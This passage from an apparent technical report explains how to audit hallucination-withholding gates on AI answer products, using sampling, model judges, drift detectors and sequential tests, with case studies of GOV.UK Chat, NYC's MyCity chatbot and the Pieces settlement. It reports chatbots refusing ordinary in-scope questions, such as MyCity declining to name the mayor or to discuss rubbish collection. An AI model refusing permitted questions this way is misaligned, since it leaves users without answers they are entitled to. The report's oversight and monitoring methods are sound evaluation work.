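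An operator replacing a gate can run the new one in shadow behind the old one. Suppose the new gate would withhold 30,000 drafts that the old one delivers, and deliver 50,000 that the old one withholds. Only these 80,000 drafts affect the comparison, so experts can label just a few hundred from each group. This works only if the operator has kept the drafts that the old gate withheld.

Shadow running can't show how people respond to a refusal, because users still receive the answers the gate would have blocked. If refused, they might reword the question, call a helpline or give up.

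### Releasing some withheld answers at random

An active gate limits what its operator can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, show that an evaluator who sees only a system's delivered predictions can't estimate how good the withheld ones are if the system always withholds certain cases. The evaluator can make that estimate if every case has at least a small chance of having its prediction delivered.

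An operator that has saved the withheld drafts can label them without releasing any, but it needs to release some to learn how refusals affect users. It can release a random half of the withheld drafts on low-risk subjects, then compare what users do after receiving a draft with what they do after a refusal.

Suppose 2,000 such drafts have scores just below the threshold and the operator releases 1,000. If 24% of users who get the draft contact staff, compared with 30% of those who are refused, refusal raises contacts by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. If 70% of these drafts are right, about 300 users also get a wrong answer during the test. That may be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about drug doses or court deadlines. A warning on the released answers would reduce the risk, but the test would then compare refusals with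 answers that carry a warning.

### An audit of one million questions

Suppose a product receives one million questions, and its gate delivers 800,000 drafts and withholds 200,000. The operator draws 500 delivered answers and 200 withheld drafts at random, and experts label them without knowing each draft's score or whether the user saw it.

| Group | Labelled | Finding | Estimate for the whole group | 95% interval |
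|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered (800,000) | 500 | 20 wrong (4%) | 32,000 missed hallucinations | 20,000–49,000 |
| Withheld (200,000) | 200 | 80 right (40%) | 80,000 false refusals | 66,000–94,000 |

These are two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. For the delivered answers, the interval runs from an error rate of about 2.5% to about 6.1%.

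Together, the two samples show that the gate stopped about 79% of wrong drafts and withheld 9.4% of right ones, much as in the example of 1,000 answers. If only false refusals count against the gate, the break-even value of *k* is again 0.67. It ranges from about 0.5 to 0.9 across the second interval, so this audit is precise enough to justify the gate for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least as bad as a false refusal.

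The estimate may not be precise enough for other decisions. If the operator has promised a selective risk below 5%, the estimate of 4% meets the limit, but the interval extends above it. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels, or 2,000 delivered answers. The intervals are also calculated as if the sampled answers were independent, so they understate the uncertainty if a few heavy users asked most of the questions.

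### Sampling more near the threshold

An operator that wants to move the threshold needs to know the error rate among drafts that scored near it, but a simple random sample may contain few of them. Suppose 100,000 of the 800,000 delivered answers scored just above the threshold. The operator labels 250 of them and finds 45 wrong (18%), then labels 250 of the other 700,000 and finds 5 wrong (2%).

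Pooling the samples gives 50 errors in 500, or 10%, which would mean 80,000 missed hallucinations. That is far too high, because half of the labels come from a group that holds only an eighth of the answers. The operator has to weight each rate by the size of its group:

(100,000 × 18%) + (700,000 × 2%) = 18,000 + 14,000 = 32,000

The extra labels near the threshold reduce the standard error of the overall estimate only from 0.88 to 0.83 percentage points. They are more useful for estimating the share of drafts near the threshold that are wrong, which is 18%. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as a false refusal, the threshold should be where about 9% of drafts are wrong, so the current one is too low.

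Masimov and colleagues faced the same problem when they reviewed 100 of 300 accepted claims. A second model had disputed 11 of the 300. The doctor reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, finding three errors in the first group and two in the second. Pooling the groups gives an error rate of 5%, but weighting each by its share of the 300 claims gives 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. They say that pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but their own figures give a factor of about 1.6.

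### Stretching human labels with a model judge

Expert labels are expensive, while a model can judge every answer. At the prices that Liu and colleagues reported, GPT-6 Sol could judge all 800,000 delivered answers for about $1,600 to $3,200. The judge makes its own errors, but the operator can measure them on the answers that experts have also labelled and subtract them. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

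estimated error rate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled answers

A label is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the judge flags 6.6% of all delivered answers. In the labelled sample of 500, it flags 35 (7%), while experts find 20 wrong (4%). The correction is 4% − 7% = −3 points, which lowers the estimate from 6.6% to 3.6%, or about 29,000 missed hallucinations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are drawn at random from the same population as the rest.

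A cheap judge doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Suppose that the 35 flags include 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 17 right ones. The 17 false alarms add so much noise to the correction that the interval is barely narrower than with human labels alone. An improved version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1:

estimated error rate = human average on the labelled answers + weight × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

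The best weight here is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 3.8%, and its interval is about a quarter narrower than with human labels alone.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

*n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of labelled answers, *N* is the total number of answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.44, so 500 labels are equivalent to about 890. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose *ρ*² is below 0.2.

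Arawjo also recommends having people label at least 30 randomly chosen answers, and warns against adjusting the judge on the same answers used for the correction. Thirty is far too few for a gate, because at an error rate of 4% the sample would contain only one or two wrong answers.

The judge must also differ from the gate's own checker. If the same model with the same cut-off does both jobs, it flags none of the delivered answers, because it has already passed them all, and its verdicts add no information. An operator that repeats the audit every week needs a further adjustment for repeated testing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides one.

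### How often judges and experts are wrong

A model judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still get the overall error rate badly wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's legal answers. It marked as wrong another 10.8% that the raters considered right, and marked as right only 0.9% that they considered wrong. The judge alone would therefore put the error rate at 37.9%, compared with 28% from the human raters. In *The RAT* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o-mini instead overstated the success of a system that answered from documents.

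This bias also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that might have adopted a false claim planted in the source. With a GPT model as judge, 94% of flags on GPT answers were correct, compared with 78% on answers from xAI's Grok. An operator that switches answering models therefore needs new human labels to correct for the judge's bias.

Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that both are right. When Masimov and colleagues gave the flagged claims to a stronger model, it repeated 113 of the first checker's 235 mistakes. Leading models can also disagree widely. Buckley and colleagues had three of them score the same answers to diagnostic cases with the same marking scheme, and the average scores they gave were 74%, 59% and 57%.

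These biases can mislead an operator who compares two gates. In one of Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on a judge's uncorrected labels found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. This happened even though the judge agreed closely with people, with a kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement.

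Experts disagree as well. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 29,511 cases in which two to five doctors judged whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of them, mostly borderline cases. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), one oncologist matched all 50 reference labels for whether evidence supported a cancer treatment, and another matched 34. The second oncologist agreed with only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels, the category that matters most for judging an abstention.

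Legal reviewers seem to agree more when they are given the right answer. In *Place Matters* (2025), two people who labelled hallucinated law agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The raters in *Beyond Case Law*, who had the official answer and the relevant documents, reached 0.88, although their task was different.

Even rare labelling mistakes can distort an audit when most answers are right. Suppose the experts catch every wrong answer but also mark 2% of right answers as wrong. If they find a 4% error rate, the true rate is about 2%. Among 800,000 answers, that means about 16,000 missed hallucinations instead of 32,000. A second expert should therefore recheck every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right.

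### Questions with no answer in the documents

An operator can also test a gate with questions for which the right response is already known. If the documents don't contain the answer, the product should decline, so the operator can grade the response without an expert checking any facts.

KnowOrNot, a free software library from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, creates such questions automatically. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe four steps:

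1. A language model splits the operator's documents into single facts.
2. It writes a question and answer for each fact.
3. The software removes questions that are too similar, so that no remaining fact should answer another fact's question.
4. It removes one fact at a time and asks the matching question.

In one example, the removed fact was that Apollo 17 was the longest Apollo mission. The model still had facts about other space missions and answered "Apollo 17". The answer is true, but nothing in the supplied text supports it, so it counts as a failure to abstain.

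Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 331 questions they wrote about Singapore's rules on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. The model declined 27% of the questions when given a basic instruction and all the remaining facts. It declined 61%, the best result, when given a strict instruction and only the five most similar facts. Only a third of its answers in the second setup were at least partly correct, so about 26% of all questions received a mostly wrong answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test had no separate gate.

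Gemini with web search was also tested as a fact-checker for these answers. It accepted 59% of the mostly wrong ones, so a gate built on it would have let most of those through.

KnowOrNot runs before launch, but an operator can send the same questions through the live product's model and gate, using a copy of the document collection that lacks the fact needed to answer. Each question should also run with the fact restored. If the gate declines both versions, it has produced a false refusal, and if it answers both, it has let through an unsupported answer. The operator has to mark these questions in the log and leave them out of the figures for real users.

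A gate that passes this test for missing facts can still fail on contradictory or outdated documents, so the operator needs planted questions for those too. The results also don't give the error rate for real users, because the operator decides how many test questions of each kind to ask.

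## Detecting that a gate has stopped working after launch

Drift is a change in the questions, documents, model or settings that makes the measurements behind a certified threshold unreliable. The gate keeps running without reporting an error, so the operator has to look for the change or its effects.

### Four changes that can break a threshold

Users can start asking kinds of question that the calibration set lacked, such as questions about early repayment after a bank begins to sell mortgages. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, used the small open model Qwen3-0.6B as a decision model. It got 73% of familiar questions right but sorted only 18% of banking requests correctly into 77 purposes, and it remained confident. The longer list of options explains much of the fall, because a fine-tuned version got 81% right when it had five purposes to choose from.

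The documents can also change. If the bank deletes an old list of fees before adding the new one, the search may return a related passage that lacks the right answer, and the gate has to detect this. In a comparable test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from each multiple-choice question, leaving only wrong answers. Their gate still answered about 60% of the questions. With the larger model Qwen3-4B, the share ranged from 28% to 86% across training runs.

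A provider can also change the model without telling the operator. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses that term for any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, including changes to hidden instructions, document search or the routing of requests between models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes across seven of the ten providers.

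Finally, the operator may change how the model runs. One setting is the temperature, the constant *T* in the formula for a decision model's probabilities. If the raw scores of two options differ by 1, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the higher-scoring option from 73% to 88%. A gate with a threshold of 80% would withhold that answer before the change and deliver it afterwards, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. Numerical precision, the number of digits the computer keeps, also matters. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) note that rounding can make the same model answer differently on different hardware, even at a temperature of zero.

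### How far changed settings can throw off a threshold

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks in twelve settings, which combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. Its conformal method gave a list of possible answers to each question, with a threshold meant to ensure that 90% of the lists contained the right answer.

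In the main test, the models ran at the lowest precision and temperature, with the threshold taken from each of the twelve settings in turn. The table shows the share of lists that contained the right answer, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Threshold from the same settings | From other settings, average | From other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
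| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

An operator can't easily predict the damage from using a threshold calibrated in other settings. On DBPedia-14, one model's lists contained the right answer more often, on average, with such a threshold. Pooling calibration data from all twelve settings didn't solve the problem: on MMLU-Pro, the lists then contained the right answer only 68.6% of the time.

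A robust alternative is to calibrate separately at every setting and use the threshold that gives the longest lists. This brought nearly all models back to the target. On MMLU-Pro, the average list grew from 7.1 to 7.5 of the ten options, though even a list of 7.1 would hardly help a user. A more elaborate method, which infers the current settings from the model's output, produced lists that averaged 8.6 options.

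A gate delivers one answer, so its equivalent is the strictest of the twelve thresholds, which leads to extra refusals. An operator who controls the settings can avoid these refusals by recording the settings and recalibrating before changing them.

### Whether a better score makes a threshold last longer

Saeed and colleagues trained decision models on four tasks, such as sorting news by topic. They certified thresholds for a 10% limit on selective risk, using held-out questions from those tasks and two others. They tested on nine altered sets of questions. Some had new subjects or a different mix of right answers, one included requests that fitted none of the listed purposes, and others had reordered, reworded or additional options. They trained each model three times, which made 27 tests per model.

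One gate used the model's highest probability as its score. Another used a score learned from the highest probability, its margin over the second-highest, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options.

| Model | Score | Tests over the 10% limit | Average selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% |
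| Qwen3-4B | Highest probability | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |

The gap is large only for the smaller model, and the counts are not independent because the tests share questions. The two scores ranked right and wrong answers about equally well, but the learned score's threshold carried over better to new tasks, probably because a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with two.

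The full SHIFT-JEV system adds more signals and sets its threshold by how familiar a question looks. It exceeded the limit in four tests with the smaller model and six with the larger, so the additions brought no clear benefit. On the two hardest sets, 30% to 60% of even the most confident decisions with the smaller model were wrong, and no threshold could have let many answers through safely.

### Looking for drift without labels

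An operator can monitor incoming questions and scores without paying anyone to label answers. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 from an altered set. Some detectors tracked the model's confidence, and others compared the embeddings of incoming questions (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) with those of familiar ones. The best of them caught 97% to 100% of the streams that introduced new subjects or requests outside the listed purposes, usually within about a dozen questions.

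The same detectors caught 0% to 1% of the streams in which only the mix of classes changed. Each question still looked familiar, and the model was as confident as before. A chi-squared test on the model's decisions caught 95% of these streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 questions. The test compares how often each decision occurs among the latest 50 with how often it used to occur:

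χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a gate normally withholds 10 of every 50 drafts, but it withholds 17 of the latest 50. The chi-squared statistic is 7²/10 + 7²/40 = 6.1. In a single test with two categories, this statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so the result suggests a change.

An alarm is a reason to have experts label some recent answers, but it doesn't show that the gate is making more errors. When the mix of classes changed, a gate with no correction for the change still had an average selective risk of 5.4% to 8.6%, within the 10% limit. The detector also raised false alarms on 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, although Saeed and colleagues had set it to stay at or below 5%.

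### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

To learn whether errors have become more common, the operator needs labeled answers. Running an ordinary significance test on them every day makes a false alarm likely. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with fresh answers each day, the chance of at least one is 64% after 20 days and 99% after 90.

Adding each day's labels to the earlier ones delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if repeated indefinitely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on two datasets. A standard test, repeated after every observation, raised an alarm on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking.

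### Evidence as a bet

Tests of this second kind are called anytime-valid because their false alarm rate holds no matter when the operator checks the results or stops the test. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as a bet.

Suppose an operator has promised that at most 5% of delivered answers are wrong and wants to detect a rise to about 15%. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and has an expert label delivered answers, chosen at random, one at a time. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 15%/5% = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 85%/95%, or about 0.895. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20.

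| Labelled answer | Wrong answers so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 1 | 1.7 |
| 13th | 2 | 2.6 |
| 19th | 3 | 4.6 |
| 24th | 4 | 8.8 |
| 29th | 5 | 16.8 |
| 31st | 6 | 45 (alarm) |

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower error rates it loses money on average. No rule for when to stop can raise a fair bet's average payout above 1. So if the operator stops on reaching 20, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) uses the same alarm level of 20 to find hidden marks in machine-written text.

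The alarm comes sooner when more answers are wrong. This bet takes roughly 43 labels to reach 20 if 15% of answers are wrong from the start, and about 300 if 10% are.

A long good record also delays the alarm. After 100 labels with four errors, the stake has shrunk to about 0.002, and a jump in the error rate to 15% then takes around 130 labels to detect. The operator can restart the bet at 1 every month, but each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. A separate bet on withheld drafts can detect a rise in false refusals.

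### Monitoring with fewer human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct a model judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to continuous monitoring. Their method computes an upper bound on the error rate before launch and a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

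The test used a small question-answering model, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone, at about step 500 with machine labels added, and at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 wrote the machine labels.

Each step used one true label, so the best result saved about 80 of 530 labels, or 15%. Measured from when the limit was passed, the wait for an alarm fell by about a third, from 250 labels to 170. Zhang and colleagues' default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen these waits. A monitor with no true labels from humans did worse, raising no alarm during an entire test on images.

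The judge can also drift, and a stricter judge makes a working product look worse. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 answers and one rescored for every five items in the stream, the method detected a real switch between two Gemini models in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs.

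### Comparing an old and a new version

When the operator knows about an update in advance, the best test is to give both versions the same questions. Suppose both are right on 420 of 500 questions and both are wrong on 40. The new version corrects 26 of the old version's errors (repairs) but gets 14 questions wrong that the old version got right (regressions), so accuracy rises from 86.8% to 89.2%.

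Only the 40 questions with different results show which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 40 would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least *b* repairs among *m* such questions is

*P* = 2⁻ᵐ × Σ C(*m*, *r*), summed over *r* from *b* to *m*

where C(*m*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* questions from *m*. For 26 of 40, it is 4.0%, which passes a 5% test. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give about 12% and miss the improvement. Kübler and colleagues use the test in the other direction, to look for regressions, and found that with enough questions it can confirm a loss of accuracy as small as 0.3%.

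*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows how to halve the number of model calls per comparison. Developers often choose the current version as the best of several candidates on a test set, and they still have its answers. If they reuse those answers, only the new version has to run, so 256 model calls give 256 comparisons instead of 128. The current version's score on that test set is probably too high, because luck likely helped it win. The inflated score makes a useless update harder to accept, and Chen and Li prove that the 5% limit on false acceptances still holds. The proof requires developers to decide how they will make the update before they see the test results.

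The audit was tested on 112 updates to two models, half trained in ways meant to help and half in ways likely to do harm. It accepted 48 of the 56 updates in the first group and one of the 56 in the second, and that one improved accuracy. On banking requests, installing every update would have cut average accuracy from 73.6% to 62.2%, while installing only those the audit accepted raised it to 79.0%. An audit with all new questions reached 78.8%, so reusing questions mainly saved model calls. The audit can also stop as soon as the remaining questions can't change the verdict, which saved 65% to 71% of the calls on harmful banking updates.

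The 5% limit applies to each update separately, so an operator who tests a worthless update every month could have up to a 46% chance of accepting at least one in a year.

To compare two versions of a model behind a gate, the operator should run each with its gate and count the wrong answers delivered and the right answers withheld. Comparing accuracy alone is not enough, because a new model can write better drafts overall but give its wrong ones higher scores, so that the old threshold lets more wrong answers through.

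### What to do after an alarm

The quickest response is to raise the threshold, which needs no new labels and immediately increases refusals. SHIFT-JEV does this automatically after an alarm. Saeed and colleagues compared it with a simpler gate that kept its threshold fixed, although the two gates also used slightly different scores. The last column gives the share of streams in which selective risk exceeded 10% after the change.

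| New questions | Model | Coverage, fixed → stricter | Selective risk | Streams over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen3-0.6B | 18% → 9% | 27% → 10% | 98% → 44% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Qwen3-4B | 67% → 59% | 16% → 13% | 100% → 84% |
| News, very uneven mix of topics | Qwen3-4B | 94% → 86% | 9% → 6% | 20% → 0% |
| Requests outside the listed purposes | Qwen3-0.6B | 14% → 5% | 7% → 9% | 20% → 38% |

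In the last row, users lost about two thirds of their answers, and the answers they still received were no safer. A higher threshold helps only if the score still separates right drafts from wrong ones, so raising it works best as a stopgap while experts label recent answers.

If an update caused the alarm, the operator can roll back to the earlier version, and refusals should return to their previous level. A rollback doesn't help if the cause was new questions or altered documents, and it works only if the provider still offers the old version under a fixed name. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented a way to request a fixed version. Only two published a list of which version each general model name currently refers to, and none let outsiders verify that the model they receive is the one the provider evaluated. An operator may therefore have to check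 for changes itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's visible output and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind.

When the questions, documents or model have changed permanently, the lasting remedy is to recalibrate the gate with new labels from the new conditions. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a smaller model replaced the one in use, and the right answer was allowed to be missing from a conformal list at most 10% of the time. The miss rate was 9.9% with a threshold set on fresh data from the new model, but reached 16.4% with one set on the old model's scores.

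Refusals can rise or fall after recalibration. When Salem and colleagues recalibrated after changing a prompt, coverage fell by almost half. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new tasks and certified new thresholds with 160 labelled questions per task. For the requests outside the listed purposes, coverage rose from zero to 45% with the smaller model and 67% with the larger, and selective risk stayed below 5%. For the banking requests, no threshold met the limit, so the gate still refused everything. For familiar questions, the new threshold delivered more of the smaller model's answers than the old one, but 11.6% of the delivered answers were wrong, above the 10% limit.

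## Audits by outsiders and the duties set by law

An operator can check its gate against its own logs, but reporters, charities and most researchers can only ask the product questions and keep the replies, as any user can.

### Testing a product from the outside

An outside audit starts with a fixed set of questions for which the auditor already knows the correct responses. Most should be answerable from the material the product covers, and the rest should have no answer, such as a question about the fee for a permit that doesn't exist. The auditor should set the scoring rules before seeing any replies, as researchers did in a preregistered test of legal research tools.

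Each question needs several runs, because a product can respond differently to the same words. If it refuses a question one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing this, and ten runs have an 11% chance. But extra runs can't replace extra questions, because replies to the same question tend to be alike. For *q* questions asked *r* times each, the replies are worth about

*q* × *r* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × *ρ*)

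independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same question. With 200 questions, five runs and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 1,000 replies are worth about 238.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes one such audit. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Most answers were accurate, but some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or stated a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The five scoring criteria included consistency, but none counted unnecessary refusals. The set was also small. Even a perfect record on 22 randomly chosen questions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

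To learn whether some people get more refusals than others, the auditor can ask each question as two different users. One version might mention a disability, or contain mistakes typical of someone writing in a second language. Suppose the auditor asks 200 questions both in standard English and with such mistakes. The product refuses only the version with mistakes in 22 pairs, and only the standard version in eight. If the mistakes made no difference, there would be a 0.8% chance that the refused version would be the one with mistakes in at least 22 of those 30 pairs.

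Dated records can reveal a change that the operator hasn't announced. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about the 2020 presidential election, it replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it replied to the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). This was a policy refusal, and it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. Two replies could also differ by chance, so ten answers on one day and ten refusals on the next would be much stronger evidence of a change.

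### What the replies don't reveal

| What the auditor wants to know | What the replies show |
|---|---|
| How often the product errs or refuses on the test questions | Both rates, with some sampling error |
| Whether a withheld answer was right | Nothing, because the suppressed draft stays with the operator |
| Why the product refused | Only the reason in the message, which may be wrong |
| Where the threshold is | Nothing, because the scores stay with the operator too |
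| Whether the model, documents or gate changed | That replies changed, but not why |
| How often real users get errors | Little, unless the test questions resemble theirs |

An outside auditor can't see suppressed drafts, so a count of unnecessary refusals overstates false refusals. Suppose all the questions in the example of 1,000 answers were answerable. The auditor would count 200 unnecessary refusals, but only 80 of them withheld a right answer. In the other 120 cases, the gate correctly stopped a wrong draft. To fix those, the operator needs a better model or better search, not a lower threshold.

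The auditor also has to decide whether to publish the questions. Others need them to check the audit, but once they are public, the operator can correct its answers to those questions and leave similar errors in place. Publishing half of them and keeping the rest for later runs is a reasonable compromise.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, made it available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May.

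GOV.UK Chat checks both users' questions and its own draft answers. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record that the UK's technology ministry published in October 2025, a language model reviews each draft for tone, language, quality and any advice it might contain. The user sees the draft only if it passes. Withholding a draft because it gives advice is a policy refusal, so this check mixes policy refusals with refusals over quality.

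Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) acknowledged that answers in an early test fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK needs and included a few hallucinations. Accuracy has since risen from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90%, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to answered questions, 1,000 questions within scope would produce 792 accurate answers and 88 inaccurate ones, and 120 would go unanswered.

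Many of the 88 failures answer only part of the question, so not all of them are hallucinations. Experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. An incomplete answer can still mislead. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported answer that left out a threshold and any request for the facts needed to tell whether it applied.

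The 120 can't be counted as false refusals either, because the published figures don't separate questions where the search found nothing from those where the model declined or the final check withheld a draft. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the developers made the product ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the service gives partial answers when the guidance doesn't fully cover a question. Giving a partial answer instead of refusing raises the answer rate, but the answer may count as inaccurate. The service publishes both its answer rate and its accuracy, so readers can see this trade-off.

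Outsiders can't reproduce either figure because the test questions are not public. There is also no new figure for the live product. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the first weeks and that performance matched the recent pilot, but it gives no rates.

A tool's performance needs to be measured again after its pilot. Open Rights Group's October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, examines a tool that summarises asylum cases for the UK's Home Office. The campaign group worked with two members of parliament to obtain information about the tool. Sample checks found higher error rates than in the pilot, and experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

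### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In 2024, reporters at The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave advice that would break the law if followed. It told landlords how to discriminate against tenants who use federal housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, as VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* recounts. The city left the chatbot online but added a warning to check its answers against the linked pages and not to use them as legal advice, according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

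By 2025, the chatbot was also refusing many questions it should have answered. City staff reviewed 48 such questions and found that it had not answered 23, including who the mayor was, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025). The comptroller, who audits city agencies, obtained internal reports that the journalists didn't have. The audit doesn't explain how staff chose the 48 questions, so the rate for all users may be different.

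The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. When they asked about disposing of business waste, it replied, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the replies. The comptroller warned that such differences could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

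The refusal message wrongly described a question about rubbish collection, a city government topic, as out of scope, so users had little reason to try again. An auditor who classified refusals by their wording would have recorded this one as a policy refusal.

The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations. The comptroller objected that the office had calculated accuracy as a share of prompts recorded with a response instead of questions asked. As a share of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's weekly report for that month also listed no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some easily.

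The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 replies, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller reported this as 71% negative feedback, and the office reported it as about 2% of all responses. Neither figure is an error rate, because the comptroller's covers only the 3% of replies that users rated, and the office's counts unrated replies as satisfactory.

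Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York City in January 2026, decided to end the city's AI chatbot to save money. On 30 January, the city had not yet set a date for taking it offline, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). VICE describes it as discontinued.

### The Pieces settlement and advertised accuracy

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the state announced a settlement with the company. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (Texas Attorney General, 2024) describes the company's accuracy figures as likely inaccurate.

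Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. That is the same number as 1 in 100,000, so to understand the two rates, a buyer would need definitions of "critical" and "severe", and would need to know whether the company counted errors per summary, per sentence or per fact. If it counted per summary, then by the rule of three, experts would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination to support the claim.

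Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate. The settlement, an "assurance of voluntary compliance", involved no payment and lasts five years, but the company told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one year on request.

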